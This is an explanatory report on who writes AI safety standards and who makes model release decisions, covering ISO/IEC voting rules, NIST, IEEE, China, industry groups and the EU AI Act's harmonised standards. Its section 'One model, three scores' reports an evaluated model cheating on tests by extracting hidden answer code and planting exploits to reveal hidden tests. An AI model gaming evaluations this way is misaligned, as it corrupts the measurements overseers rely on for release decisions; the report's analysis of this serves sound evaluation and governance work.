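# Who sets AI safety standards and who decides on the release of AI models

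## What are technical standards and release decisions, and how are they connected?

A technical standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written specification of how to build, test or manage an AI system that a recognised body has agreed or people in the field have adopted in practice. A release decision settles whether a developer makes an AI model available, to whom, in what form and with which safeguards. The two are connected when a test result determines what happens to a model. Someone measures what the model can do and compares the result with a limit, and on that basis the developer releases the model, restricts it or keeps it in-house. Standards bodies, which draft and approve standards, work in this area alongside governments, outside testers and the companies that build the models.

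### What counts as a standard

HZN, the Croatian standards institute, uses the general definition of a standard as a document that is based on consensus, approved by a recognised body, and gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Standards are voluntary by default, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) includes this in its definition of a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Legislation can give a standard more weight, as it does for the harmonised standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request.

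In AI, "standard" can refer to any of four kinds of document, each with a different purpose. Someone who hears that a company "meets the standard" needs to know which kind is meant.

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). Their joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, prepared the text. An organisation that conforms to the standard must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, choose controls and keep records of all this. It must also set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but it decides what those criteria are. Its designated management then approves the plan for treating the risks and accepts any that remain. Two companies could therefore both conform even if one released a model that the other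 would have held back.

A test method specifies how to measure some property of a system. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places test methods in a layer of procedures, separate from standards, although it assigns both layers to standards organisations. For instance, a law may require AI systems to be fair, a standard spells out what fairness involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool carries out the assessment, and a certificate records the result. The European definition of a standard is broader and includes test methods, so a published test method can reasonably be called a standard. Agarwal and Nene's examples of test methods include ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks.

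For large language models, the methods are much less settled. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, drafted NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document on automated benchmark tests, and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

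A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which stricter safeguards or a different release decision apply. Developers usually set their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also states what happens when a model reaches one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Laws can also set thresholds. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The amount of computation used in training is only a proxy for ability. Toh and Jain call this proxy coarse, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. A threshold based on ability directly needs a test method to determine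 whether a model has reached it.

Lastly, document formats specify what a developer has to write down and under which headings. A typical example is the model report, which accompanies a model and sets out its test results, known risks and safeguards. A simpler example is the "statement of applicability" in ISO/IEC 42001, in which an organisation lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Such formats do not make a model safer, but they do make gaps visible, because an empty heading is easier to spot than a missing topic in a document that the developer structured as it liked.

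### Standards that nobody voted on

Much of the guidance for testing advanced models never went through a standards body. METR, a nonprofit research group, is an evaluator, meaning that it tests what models can do or tend to do. It wrote an example protocol for testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations. The document does not cover the special problems of agent testing and refers readers to other texts for them, including NIST AI 800-2 and METR's protocol. Such references can give a research group's working method standing without any vote.

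Safety frameworks spread in a similar way. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Each company defined its own thresholds.

The informal route is attractive in a field where models change every few months, because a useful method can spread as soon as someone publishes it. But people who would have objected to the method may get no say. A formal European standard must be based on consensus, and the law requires the organisations that write it to encourage small firms, consumer groups and social stakeholders to take part. These requirements don't apply to a method that spreads by imitation. People may also start to rely on a number before they have agreed on how to compute it.

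### The four choices in a release decision

A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so public debate about release tends to be only about whether the developer publishes them. Two earlier works introduced more detailed terms for describing release, which most later writing on the subject uses.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) replaced the choice between open and closed release with six levels, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

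| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes not even the knowledge that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Simple use through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator |
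| Cloud or API | A connection through which their own software can query the model, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, while the developer withholds other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

The levels form an imperfect scale. Staged release is a timetable, and Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would count as downloadable today. A developer's own staff may also use a "fully closed" model that outsiders cannot access.

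Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice. Gating restricts a model to approved users or blocks certain functions. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or a download, but downloads are harder to control because any recipient can pass the file on. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that a file of model weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the weights. Shevlane called this structured access and distinguished two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by altering the model or building a copy.

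GPT-3 was Shevlane's early example of structured access. OpenAI approved users one by one and classed their purposes as generally safe, forbidden or to be judged case by case. It could also monitor how people used the model and cut off those who broke the rules. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI only held back the larger versions for a time, and nothing controlled how people used a version once it was released.

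Together, the two works describe the four parts of a release decision. The first is whether to release the model at all, which means moving from fully closed to any other level of access. The second is who gets access, which is set by gating. The third is the form of release, which ranges from a hosted interface to downloadable weights. The fourth is the safeguards, which are Shevlane's controls.

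These choices constrain one another, and the form of release constrains the safeguards most. Shevlane describes how Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users could then either generate no text or find substitute code online and use the model without restrictions. A developer can change the rules for a hosted model after release, but nobody can recall published weights.

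An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, is not automatically open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes this definition and observes that many AI firms claim openness on only some of these points.

Releasing a model also does not guarantee access to it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Meta had nominally released the model to everybody, but far fewer people could run it themselves. Others could rent the hardware or pay a hosting company.

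### One model, three scores

In 2023, Solaiman found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body to set one. Capability thresholds now partly serve as that standard, and a case from June 2026 shows how much release decisions based on them depend on the test method.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that the model completes 50% of the time, not how long the model runs (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

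Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

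Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety framework had a release gate under which models with a time horizon of 24 hours or more go only to approved users and all others go to the public. Under METR's standard scoring rule, Sol would go to the public. Under either of the other two rules, it would go only to approved users. This difference comes entirely from the scoring rule, since the model and its recorded attempts at the tasks are the same in all three cases.

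There is a case for each of the three rules. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure what work the model can do when it keeps to the task. But under this rule, a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly gets a lower score and so passes a safety gate more easily. If the gate exists because of worry about hacking, the exploits are evidence of the ability in question, which is a reason to count them in some way. Discarding them is less neutral than it looks, because it left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

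Even with a fixed scoring rule, the framework would need to specify whether the gate applies to the best estimate or to the upper end of the confidence interval. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one, and the hypothetical limit of 24 hours lies inside both. If the gate applied to the upper end, Sol would fall under it on every scoring rule. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which could change the test result.

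METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Instead, it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement and less mechanical than a numerical release threshold would imply.

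### Who holds the power

Any gate of this kind raises three questions of power: who chooses the measure, who sets the threshold, and who acts on the result.

The choice of measure looks technical, and it may not be made by any single body. In August 2026, NIST sought comments on a draft framework that would give organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That suits a field with many kinds of system, but a developer could also, in good faith, pick the measure on which its model appears least dangerous.

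Toh and Jain distinguish three ways to decide how restricted access to a model should be. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can write limits into law, which has more authority but is slower. The third option, which they recommend, is for an independent body to certify the classification. Shevlane had already suggested that governments or civil society bodies might set standards for which capabilities developers make available, in what form and to whom, in response to the criticism that structured access concentrates power among developers.

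Whoever runs a test does not necessarily have the power to act on the result. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation before it was published. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the public should therefore not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

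## Who writes technical standards for AI safety?

No single organisation writes the technical standards for AI safety. Committees of national standards institutes, an engineers' association, government agencies and industry groups all publish documents that a developer might follow. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international AI and AI-related standards and describes firms that are unsure which ones to comply with.

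The bodies differ mainly in who decides on a text and in what happens to a company that ignores it.

| Body | Main output | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | International AI standards | National standards institutes, one vote per country | Voluntary, unless a law or contract makes a standard compulsory |
| IEEE | Engineering standards and test procedures | People or companies that join the ballot on a draft | Voluntary |
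| NIST and CAISI | Frameworks, guidance, test methods | The agency, after public comment | Voluntary |
| China's national committees | National standards | Committees draft, state authorities approve | Mandatory or recommended, depending on the type |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports on good practice | Member companies | None beyond what members accept |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks | Members of the consortium | None, though buyers can compare scores |

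### How SC 42 approves a standard

SC 42 dates from 2017, and ANSI, the American standards institute, runs its secretariat. According to an archived ISO page, the committee had six published standards, 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020. ISO now lists 59 SC 42 standards as contributing to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which is an unusual measure of the committee's output but suggests growth.

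SC 42's members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. Companies have no vote, but their employees can join working groups as experts. Outside organisations can apply for liaison status, and those with the highest grade can propose projects and nominate experts but cannot vote. IEEE, MLCommons, the OECD and the European Commission have that grade. The Frontier Model Forum is not on SC 42's list of liaisons.

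ISO and IEC recently merged their rulebooks. The new edition, the Directives that ISO/IEC (2026) published, took effect on 5 October 2026 and sets out these stages:

1. **Proposal.** Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the project. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of them must also commit experts to it.
2. **Preparation.** A working group of experts writes a working draft.
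3. **Committee stage.** National bodies normally have eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the chair can extend this to 16. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to a hearing but no veto.
4. **Enquiry.** All national bodies, including observers, vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
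5. **Approval.** If the committee makes technical changes after that vote, it normally sends out a final draft for a six-week vote. If it makes none, it skips this stage.
6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks.

An ISO project now has 36 months to reach approval. An international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, and ISO will automatically cancel a project that still isn't ready (ISO, 2026).

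In both the enquiry vote and the final vote, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical comments.

Take an invented committee with 32 participating members. Twenty vote for a draft, eight vote against it with technical reasons, four abstain, and no observers vote. That leaves 28 votes that count:

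- In favour: 20 ÷ 28 = 71.4%, which passes the two-thirds test.
- Against: 8 ÷ 28 = 28.6%, which fails the one-quarter test.

The draft fails, although supporters outnumber opponents 20 to 8. If one opponent switched sides, exactly 25% of the votes would be negative and the draft would pass.

When only participating members vote, the one-quarter test is always harder to pass, because a draft with no more than 25% against has at least 75% in favour. Observers' votes can change this, since they count only towards the one-quarter test. If five observers had voted for the draft in the example, the negative share would have dropped to 8 ÷ 33, or 24.2%, and the draft would have passed.

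Abstentions make a draft easier to block. Stopping a draft takes nine votes against it if all 32 members vote, but only six if 12 abstain. In *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), ISO's technical management board defended abstention on new proposals as a legitimate choice for members that lack national experts or have not reached a national position. Many countries could lack experts or a position on advanced AI, and if they also abstained on a draft standard, a handful of others could stop it.

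Blocking a draft usually only delays it. The committee can revise the text and vote again, return to an earlier stage, or cancel the project. It can also turn the draft into a Technical Specification, a document with lower standing for subjects still under development. A specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote, so the 20 to 8 vote that blocked the standard would be enough to publish much the same text as a specification.

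### ISO/IEC 42001, from draft to certificate

The AI management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 went through these stages under the older rules. By the end of 2022, SC 42 had finished the proposal and drafting stages, and national bodies were considering the enquiry draft. According to a notice on the AI Standards Hub, anyone in Britain with a free account at BSI, the national standards institute, could comment on the draft until 2 January 2023.

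SC 42's first working group then prepared the final draft. National bodies voted on it from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO and IEC published the standard, which is 51 pages long (ISO/IEC, 2023), on 18 December. The committee had already settled most of the text when British comments closed, but publication took another eleven and a half months.

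An organisation can hire an outside certification body to check whether it meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for managing AI, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

The standard covers any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature", that provides or uses products or services with AI in them, according to the ISO/IEC (2023) summary. A hospital that buys a scheduling assistant could hold the same certificate as a company that trains the most capable models in the world. The standard contains no pass mark for dangerous abilities, and one would make no sense for the hospital.

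Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help users write malware, and its managers accept the risk under the company's own criteria. A certifier could object if the company had skipped the assessment or ignored its criteria, but the standard would give it little basis for calling those criteria too lax.

Such a certificate still has some value. If something goes wrong, a certified company should have a record of who accepted which risk and why, which a company without any process would lack. But a customer who wants to know whether a model is safe also needs test results for that model.

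The process standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover all the quality-management requirements in the EU AI Act, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. The European committee JTC 21 has therefore drafted a separate standard for quality management.

SC 42's more recent work touches on advanced models but isn't specific to them. By December 2025, its members had approved amendments that add generative AI to its standards on terminology and machine learning. They were also voting on a standard for recording events in AI systems and, until 16 February 2026, on guidance for human oversight of AI systems. In 2026 the committee registered a project to give advice on implementing 42001, including the skills professionals need to do so, according to an ISO project page. This work is useful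 groundwork, but little in it would settle whether a developer should release a model with strong hacking abilities.

### IEEE, NIST and CAISI

IEEE, an international association of engineers, works without national delegations. Depending on the project, individuals or organisations join the group that votes on a draft. An engineer who helps to form a national position in SC 42 can cast a personal vote in an IEEE ballot of individuals. To pass, a draft needs ballots from at least 75% of the group and approval from at least 75% of those who vote yes or no.

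Some IEEE standards come closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to measuring an AI system. Agarwal and Nene cite IEEE 7001-2021, which defines measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and IEEE 3129-2023, which sets out test procedures for the robustness of image-recognition services. Two testers applying IEEE 3129 to the same service could expect comparable results. But a test method for image recognition can't show whether a language model can plan a cyberattack, and most of the worry about frontier models (the most capable ones) concerns abilities of that kind.

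NIST writes a draft, invites comments and then decides on the final text itself, without a ballot. Its best-known AI document is the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary guide that organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that uses it works out where its system could do harm, measures those risks and decides what to do about them. The framework leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

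An agency that decides alone can move quickly, but its programme depends on who is in government. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told NIST to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In January 2025, according to Faveri and colleagues, the Trump administration revoked the order and asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it. No single government could redirect SC 42 this way, because it would have only one vote.

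CAISI, which drafted NIST's guidance on automated benchmark tests, now does much of the American work on frontier models. In February 2026, NIST announced CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to make agents secure and able to work with one another. The initiative is a plan of work, so developers can't test an agent against it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, lists the initiative among the main American measures.

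CAISI also works with government testing institutes abroad through the NAAIMES network. The members have tested AI agents together, and in February 2026 they published the points they agree on about automated evaluations. Their agreement could matter more for frontier models than a formal vote, because the institutes that agree on a method also run the tests.

### China's national standards

In China, standards are harder to separate from regulation, where some national standards are mandatory (prefix GB) and others are recommended (GB/T). Technical committees draft the standards and state authorities approve them. The most important committee for AI security is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

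Regulators often create a duty first, and a standard then specifies the technical details. In March 2025, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries issued rules on labelling AI-generated content, and a mandatory national standard sets out what the labels must look like. Companies must by law follow a mandatory standard, whereas standards published by SC 42, IEEE or NIST aren't legally binding on their own.

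The World Internet Conference report also lists Chinese rules on human-like AI services from April 2026 and a policy document on agents from May 2026. Like the labelling rules, they are organised by type of service and use. Chinese industry also works on frontier risks. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China organised companies to sign a safety commitment, which is more like the voluntary promises of Western developers than a GB standard. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the World Internet Conference report, so it is a good source on which Chinese measures exist, but not an independent assessment of how well they work.

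### Industry groups

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share and publish safety practices for the most advanced models. Its reports have no formal standing, but its members train many of these models, so they can adopt an agreed practice without waiting for a regulator or a vote, and drop it without anyone's approval.

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks. It became known for testing how fast hardware runs AI software, and later added AILuminate, which measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers when users ask for something harmful. AILuminate doesn't test the most a model could do in the hands of a skilled attacker, so a good score can't rule out a dangerous ability. As a liaison organisation, MLCommons can propose projects to SC 42, so its test methods could become part of an international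 standard.

Frontier developers also made joint commitments outside these groups, at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The commitments cover safety assessments, capability thresholds and release decisions, and each company carries them out through its own safety framework.

### Does any formal standard set a capability threshold?

ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, the formal documents closest to the question, both leave the organisation to set the limit. SC 42's draft standard 42102, which national bodies were voting on in mid-2026, deals with AI methods and capabilities. According to ISO's summary, it offers a set of descriptors so that people can characterise AI systems in the same terms. Two laboratories could use it to describe a model's abilities consistently and still disagree about whether to release it.

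These examples show that the best-known general standards leave the decision to developers and lawmakers. But there are so many AI standards that a committee somewhere may have adopted a threshold.

A committee would struggle to agree on a numerical limit because it would first need an accepted way to measure the ability. METR's three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. The limit might also go out of date during the 36 months that a project may take. The World Internet Conference report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, but it defines frontier AI without any fixed number for size or training computation because the frontier keeps moving.

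A committee could avoid part of this by standardising the test method and leaving someone else, such as a regulator, to set the limit and change it when necessary. The standard might specify how to run a hacking test, score cheating and report uncertainty. Developers' results would then at least be comparable.

### Broad consent or speed

Laboratories and evaluators get their methods into use sooner than formal standards bodies do. The UK AI Security Institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, based on evaluations of more than 30 systems. Under the new ISO rules, a formal project that began that month could still be awaiting approval in late 2029 if it received the full extension.

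The case for leaving the work to laboratories and evaluators rests on expertise as well as speed. They work directly with the models and know where tests fail. Formal committees often lack people with this experience. According to ETUC, European Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that the long delays to Europe's AI standards came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. A committee with too few specialists can produce a weak test even if it follows every procedural rule.

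A company can set its own threshold without anyone else's consent and raise it when a competitor releases a stronger model. By contrast, SC 42 has to answer every comment it receives, opponents can appeal, and a text needs support from a large majority of the countries that vote. ISO and IEC members can then adopt the text as a national standard, and World Trade Organization rules give international standards a special status. The first edition of a standard can also stay unchanged for up to five years, so companies and certifiers know what they are working towards, whereas scores from a test that changes every few months are hard to compare over time.

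However, the need for broad consent favours standards that let each organisation choose its own limits, because these are easier to agree on than standards that would force some members' companies to hold back a product. This may be part of the reason the best-known AI standard is about management. If so, more time and more experts would not be enough to get a capability threshold through SC 42, because members would disagree about whose models it restricts.

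The slow route seems worth the wait for terminology, record-keeping and management, where little is lost if the text is a few years old, but probably not for tests of dangerous abilities, at least while the methods change this fast. ISO and IEC have a faster procedure that could suit such tests. When the need is urgent, a committee can adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published and issue it as a Publicly Available Specification. The chair can start the eight-week ballot, and approval takes a simple majority of the participating members that vote, which would be 15 of the 28 in the earlier example.

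An evaluator's protocol for testing agents could get international recognition this way within months. It would have less consensus behind it than a full standard, and ISO/IEC limit such documents to six years and allow competing ones on the same subject. A committee of national bodies, rather than the evaluator's own researchers, would decide when the ISO version changes.

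## How do standards become legal duties in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives technical standards legal weight without making them compulsory. The Act sets duties in general terms, European standards bodies work out the technical detail, and a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have met the duty. The EU has regulated product safety in much the same way since 1985.

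The method applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act identifies mostly by use, such as recruitment, credit checks or law enforcement. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts can also count as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, have separate duties. For now, they use a code of practice because no standards exist for these models.

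### From requirement to presumption

The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the process in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It has six steps:

1. The AI Act sets an essential requirement, which describes a result and leaves the method open. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.
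2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write standards for the requirements. They may decline.
3. Experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee that the two organisations set up in 2021, draft each standard.
4. National standards institutes collect public comments on the draft, in a stage known as the enquiry, and vote on it.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which lawyers call citing the standard.
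6. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, can now follow the standard and gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

Before citation, a standard has no legal effect under the Act, even if CEN and CENELEC have already published it.

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is the European Commission's current request to JTC 21. It covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system complies).

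Under the request, each standard needs an Annex Z, which links its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. This matters to companies because the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. Drafters can't claim to cover a requirement with a clause that only refers to another standard. If the standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

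The Commission follows the drafting closely. In February 2026 it had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't vote or write the text. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

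For the final assessment, the Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, for example, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

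As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if suitable standards don't arrive. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Article 17 and the first cited standard

Article 17, for example, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building the AI system and keeping it compliant. The article lists 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. It gives little detail on how to handle any of them, except that the effort should be proportionate to the provider's size.

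The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a way to specify the AI Act's requirements in detail. The standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses, and their management systems serve different purposes.

The request to JTC 21 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act addresses harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's management standards define risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which includes threats to an organisation's own goals.

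Suppose a company's software ranks job applicants and marks down older ones. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would assess the effects on applicants but judge those effects by its own risk criteria. Under Article 17, its management system must ensure compliance with the Act, so the company couldn't accept a breach just because the likely cost was within its own limits.

JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, for providers in any sector.

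The public enquiry on the draft standard began on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the formal vote as closing on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

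Suppose the recruitment company adopts EN 18286 and an authority later asks whether it complies with Article 17. The company can show that it follows the standard and use Annex Z to match its procedures to the article. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Without the standard, the company would have to argue from Article 17's brief wording that its procedures were good enough.

But following EN 18286 wouldn't protect the company if poor training data made the software treat older applicants unfairly. The company would have to show separately that it met Article 10, which deals with data, because a good procedure for checking data doesn't create a presumption that the data are good.

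EN 18286, which covers quality management, also fits the system a little awkwardly. In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on a company's competence or resources, and quality management is largely about the company. The recitals of the 2025 request mention the presumption only for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. This may not matter in practice, since the Commission in its reply treats Article 17, on quality management, as a provision that a standard can cover. The law firm Arthur Cox takes the same view in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026), telling providers that they will benefit from the presumption.

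### Late standards and a later law

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to match the final text of the Act and give the drafters more time.

The new deadline was August 2026, according to slides by JTC 21's secretariat in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). One copy of the request gives 31 August 2025, but that would have left the drafters only ten weeks, and August 2026 fits better with the request's expiry on 28 February 2027.

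The secretariat blamed the delay on the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who were new to writing standards. Commission officials complained to JTC 21 about a different problem, a shortage of technical expertise. The committee may have had plenty of people but too few who knew both AI and how to write a standard.

In autumn 2025, CEN and CENELEC introduced a fast-track procedure, described in the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). They reduced the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts, on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, to a smaller drafting group. The public could still comment during the enquiry, which remained as the last step, but national institutes would not get a separate formal vote afterwards.

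Several members of the technical committee objected that the changes would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. Supporters replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry kept the process open.

The objectors had a point, because people can influence an early draft more easily than a nearly finished one. This matters especially for bias, where the choice of measure can look technical but affect who gets a job or a loan. But a slower process would have left companies with legal duties and no standard to help them comply.

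EN 18286 can't settle the argument because it went through a formal vote, according to the catalogue entry, and its subject is not among those that CMS lists for the smaller group. The test will be whether the fast-tracked drafts pass the enquiry and the Commission's assessment without major changes.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties themselves. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

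| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the recitals attribute the delay partly to the late standards and partly to slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if JTC 21 hasn't finished the remaining standards.

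Without the Omnibus, the duties for the listed uses would have started about ten weeks before the citation of EN 18286 took effect. During those weeks, providers would have had to comply with Article 17 and all the other requirements without any cited standard.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch systems, such as recruitment software, that may stay outside these rules as long as their design remains much the same. A separate rule covers systems meant for use by public authorities.

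As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited under the AI Act. On 2 December, Arthur Cox described it as the first and mentioned no others. A provider can therefore presume conformity on quality management, but not yet on system accuracy, data quality or human oversight.

The drafters of the remaining standards now have more time than they expected when CEN and CENELEC introduced the fast track, which weakens the case for shortcuts. They can't use all of it for drafting, because the Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption, and companies will need time to put each standard into practice. The request expires in February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it if much of the work is unfinished by then.

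### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The request to JTC 21 covers only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025, and the AI Act lets them use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 and appointed independent experts to chair the working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Matthias Samwald and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups that drafted the safety and security chapter. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the work on transparency and copyright.

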